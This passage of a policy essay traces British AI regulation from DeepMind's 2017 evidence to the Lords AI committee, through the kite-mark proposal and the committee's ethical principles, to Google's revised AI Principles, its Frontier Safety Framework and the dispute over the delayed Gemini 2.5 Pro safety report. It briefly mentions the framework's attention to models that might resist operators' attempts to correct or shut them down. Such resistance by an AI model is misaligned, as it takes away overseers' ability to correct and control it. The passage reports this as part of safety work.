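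The argument over price has continued in Parliament. Baroness Kidron, a peer who campaigns on technology policy, wanted the government to treat certain valuable public datasets as "sovereign data assets". In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies*, she repeated a technology entrepreneur's claim that companies were lobbying heavily for NHS patient data through a planned national data library and making a familiar offer to cut NHS bureaucracy in return.

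In 2026 another Lords committee, the Science and Technology Committee, was examining AI in the NHS (*Innovation in the NHS*, 2026). BCS, the professional body for computing, told that inquiry that the NHS still needed a coherent national framework for secure access to data. BCS blamed weak public trust more on poor communication about how data was used than on the use itself. Poor communication was also Denham's main complaint about the Royal Free in 2017.

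## Regulation or company commitments

The Information Commissioner could act on the Royal Free transfer because data protection law already covered it. Britain had no general law on AI, and in question 10 the committee asked whether it should have one.

### What DeepMind told the committee

The committee quotes neither DeepMind nor Google in its section on regulation, so DeepMind's written answer to question 10, if it gave one, is unknown. Where the committee cites DeepMind on matters related to the government's role, the subjects are open data and the NHS's lack of resources for exploring AI. Both citations concern what public bodies could supply rather than restrictions they should impose.

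The submission touched on self-regulation. The House of Lords report cites it three times on open data and NHS records, and a fourth time, in paragraph 405, on DeepMind Ethics & Society. DeepMind wrote that this unit would help it "explore and understand the real world impacts of AI" and would help society steer those impacts for everyone's benefit. The wording is close to the unit's public launch statement, and is consistent with the submission having been written after the launch on 3 October. The committee put DeepMind among companies that were writing their own ethical principles, such as IBM and the accounting software firm Sage, and thought it had gone "one stage further" by creating a unit.

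The visit note, a separate source, is more direct about regulation. The committee recorded a concern that premature regulation could hinder development and further research, but not who raised it. Eight members met Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Joe Ledsam, and anyone present could have raised it. The concern was probably DeepMind's, since it appears among the company's other views on working in the UK.

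The same entry in the note records that the group discussed whether a kite mark for AI products could be a first step towards an "industry-led regulatory framework". The British Standards Institution's Kitemark is a label that manufacturers can put on products such as motorcycle helmets once the institution has tested them against a published standard.

A kite mark needs a standard that a product can fail, and in 2017 there were few such standards for AI. The British Standards Institution told the committee about its 2016 guide to the ethical design of robots, but the guide offered advice and had no pass mark. A kite mark might have suited an app like Streams, because testers could check its alerts against the NHS protocol. But it would have missed the problem at the Royal Free, where the app worked and the fault was in how records were handled. It also fits poorly with DeepMind's larger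 aim, because a general-purpose learning system has no single job to test, unlike a helmet.

### The case for binding rules

Many witnesses shared the worry about regulating too early. The Law Society advised waiting until AI had developed further and any gaps in the law were clearer. Kemp Little, a law firm, said very specific legislation could be almost out of date by the time it was enacted. Joseph Reger of Fujitsu went furthest, telling members that AI "does not need regulation because it is a competitive race".

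Rights groups focused on the person affected by a decision. The committee drew on ARTICLE 19's *Submission of Evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2017) to identify gaps in Article 22, the European rule on automated decisions. ARTICLE 19 is a London-based group that advocates freedom of expression in Britain and abroad. According to the committee, people lost the rule's protection if they gave explicit consent or if a human took part in the decision. On that reading, a lender could weaken an applicant's position by adding a consent box to the form.

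The gaps that ARTICLE 19 identified are a reason to improve the law, and a kite mark would not fill them. Someone wrongly refused a loan needs a right to challenge the decision, which a label on the lender's software does not provide. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, wanted an independent body with the legal and technical expertise to examine algorithms. ORBIT, a research ethics observatory, proposed an AI regulator with the power to enforce standards.

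The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge group that studies threats to human survival, took a longer-term view. Its submission, Beard's *Lords AI Committee written evidence*, opened with the benefits AI could bring, which suggests that the contributors did not want the technology stopped. Beard and three colleagues who contributed to the evidence, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report with 26 authors that the committee cited. One of its warnings was that criminals could automate the writing of fraudulent emails tailored to each victim, and a quality mark for software would not deter them.

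Researchers at the Centre's sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also warned the committee about an AI "arms race" in which countries neglect safety and ethics to get ahead. If they are right, voluntary standards are weak because a company or country will keep to them only while it can do so without falling too far behind its rivals. But such a race would also weaken purely national law, since a strict British rule would not bind a developer elsewhere.

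Two witnesses disagreed more directly about whether companies could regulate themselves. Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, thought firms with ethics boards and open policies would attract more customers. Mike Lynch, who founded the software company Autonomy, said voluntary measures could not work because nobody had agreed what was acceptable, and that only law would work. Burbidge's argument holds when the people at risk are also the people paying. It is weak in the Royal Free case, where DeepMind's customer was the hospital and the records belonged to patients who had never heard of the arrangement.

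### What the committee decided

The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate". It said existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors, and the new Government Office for AI should work with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body the government was setting up, to find gaps in regulation. Because this would mean more work for regulators, the committee wanted the National Audit Office to advise on whether they, and especially the Information Commissioner's Office, had enough money.

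Part of the reasoning was practical. Chris Reed, the law professor, said no single regime could apply to every AI system. Jerry Fishenden, a visiting professor at the University of Surrey, pointed out that if the law covered only "AI" software, some suppliers would stop calling their products AI. Javier Ruiz Diaz of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, feared that a new regulator would overlap with many existing ones. The committee also complained that few witnesses had made clear what specific regulation it should consider. This is a fair criticism of the case for immediate action, but it supports drafting better proposals as much as it supports waiting.

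In place of a new law, the committee proposed a shared ethical code for companies and public bodies, starting from five principles:

1. People should develop AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should operate intelligibly and fairly.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the privacy or data rights of a person, a family or a community.
4. Every citizen is entitled to an education that helps them thrive alongside AI, mentally, emotionally and economically.
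5. Nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The committee knew that such lists may have no effect on what companies do. It had asked Timothy Lanfear how Nvidia ensured its staff followed the company's principles, and he admitted that he struggled to answer. The committee therefore suggested that an outside body, perhaps the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, oversee the organisations that signed the code and withdraw its "seal of approval" in extreme cases. The code could later become the basis for legislation.

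Much of this is compatible with the views in the visit note. There would be no AI law for the time being, and a recognisable mark would reassure the public. The first principle is also close to DeepMind's own language about benefit for all. But the kite mark would have applied to a product, while the committee's seal would apply to an organisation's conduct and could be withdrawn by someone outside the industry. The committee was also stricter on intelligibility than DeepMind's known statements, and it urged the government and the competition authority to review the big technology companies' control of data, including Alphabet's. The overlap does not show that DeepMind persuaded anybody, since the trade body techUK, the Law Society and several academics had all argued against new AI legislation, and the footnotes name them.

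The government welcomed the report in its reply, and British policy followed this approach for years. In a white paper of March 2023, ministers again left AI to existing regulators. They set out five principles of their own but created no new legal duties. The committee had also asked for a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The government held its first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

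### Google's promises, and how they changed

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, two months after the committee reported. Employees had protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. The principles listed seven objectives and four kinds of application Google would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. A month later Hassabis, Suleyman and Shane Legg signed a public pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons, which is close to the committee's fifth principle.

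In February 2025 Google rewrote the principles and dropped the list of forbidden applications. Hassabis announced the change with James Manyika, who had been an outside fellow of DeepMind Ethics & Society before he joined Google. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security, among other goals. Google still commits in the new text to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

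A company can have respectable reasons to help defend a democracy, and Google may have been right to change its mind. The way it did so is more troubling for anyone relying on company commitments. Google could replace a ban on weapons, which outsiders can check, with a promise of "appropriate" human oversight, which leaves more room for argument, without asking anybody. If the 2018 list had been part of a code like the committee's, an overseer could at least have demanded an explanation or withdrawn its seal.

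Google has meanwhile made more detailed promises about its most capable models. In May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company agreed to publish a frontier safety framework with thresholds for risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

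Google DeepMind had released the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework a few days earlier. The framework defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. One level concerns help with serious cyberattacks. Staff test models regularly and set a lower alert threshold to give themselves time to prepare before a model reaches the critical level. The company then decides how tightly to guard the model against theft and whether its safeguards are good enough for release. In the third version, of September 2025, Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist their operators' attempts to correct or shut them down.

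This is far more specific than anything DeepMind is known to have offered the committee in 2017. It also suits general-purpose systems better than a kite mark does, because it is based on what a model could do if misused instead of what its maker sells it for. But Google DeepMind chooses the levels, runs most of the tests and judges the results.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an experimental release. About three weeks later it published a model card, a short summary of the model's properties and tests, and at the end of April it published a fuller account. Google disclosed in these documents that the model had crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, a warning level under the framework, but had not reached the critical level. The public had been using the model for weeks before Google disclosed this.

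Critics said that releasing the preview without a safety report appeared to break several pledges, including commitments Google made to the White House in 2023 and a voluntary international code of conduct from October of that year, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They asked Google DeepMind to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to give a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

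A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that its models went through "rigorous safety checks" and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

Both sides had a point. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on each model, so Google could say that it had kept its word. But a safety report is meant to let outsiders judge a model's risks before they are exposed to them. A report that comes three weeks late fails to do this, and calling the release experimental does not change what the public could do with the model.

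The government was asked about this twice in the summer of 2025. The first question, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), was whether the technology secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance. The minister Feryal Clark replied on 2 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the AI Security Institute was in continuing discussions with the major developers. The second question was more direct, and sought the government's assessment of whether Google had complied in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Parallel Parliament, Clark began her answer on 7 July with the same words. She had little else to threaten Google with, because there is no penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments.

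### Parliament and the law since then

No DeepMind employee gave oral evidence to the AI committee in 2017, but Parliament has since questioned the company more directly. Zoubin Ghahramani, Google DeepMind's vice-president of research, appeared before the Lords Communications and Digital Select Committee on 21 November 2023 to discuss large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). He had also met the AI committee in Cambridge in November 2017, as an academic working on trust in AI. He and two colleagues told members then that the aim should be trustworthy systems, not simply more trust, because people would sometimes be right to be sceptical.

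The Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, has also called Google's global head of human rights to answer questions on AI, including on transparency and accountability. DeepMind had once offered its ethics unit and the Independent Review Panel as reassurance on both subjects. In its public response about Gemini, the company relied instead on published commitments and outside testing.

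DeepMind has also drawn closer to the government. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the technology department and the company set out a "shared intent" to work together on scientific research and AI security. Peers asked how the government would keep AI in public services safe and accountable under this partnership. Baroness Lloyd's reply of February 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that Google DeepMind would exchange more technical information with the AI Security Institute. That should give officials a better understanding of the models. But the institute is not a regulator, and it depends on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests.

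American states have moved faster towards binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to release a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. It defines deployment as making the model available to others, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. This addresses much of PauseAI's complaint, although a company might still try to claim that an "experimental" release falls under the exception. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

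The United States still relies on voluntary promises at the federal level. In July 2023, Google and six other companies committed to the White House that, among other things, they would test their models internally and externally before release. The commitments set no common standard for the tests, a problem the kite mark would also have faced in 2017.

Britain still has no general AI statute. The Labour government promised in July 2024 to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models, but it did not introduce a bill to do so.
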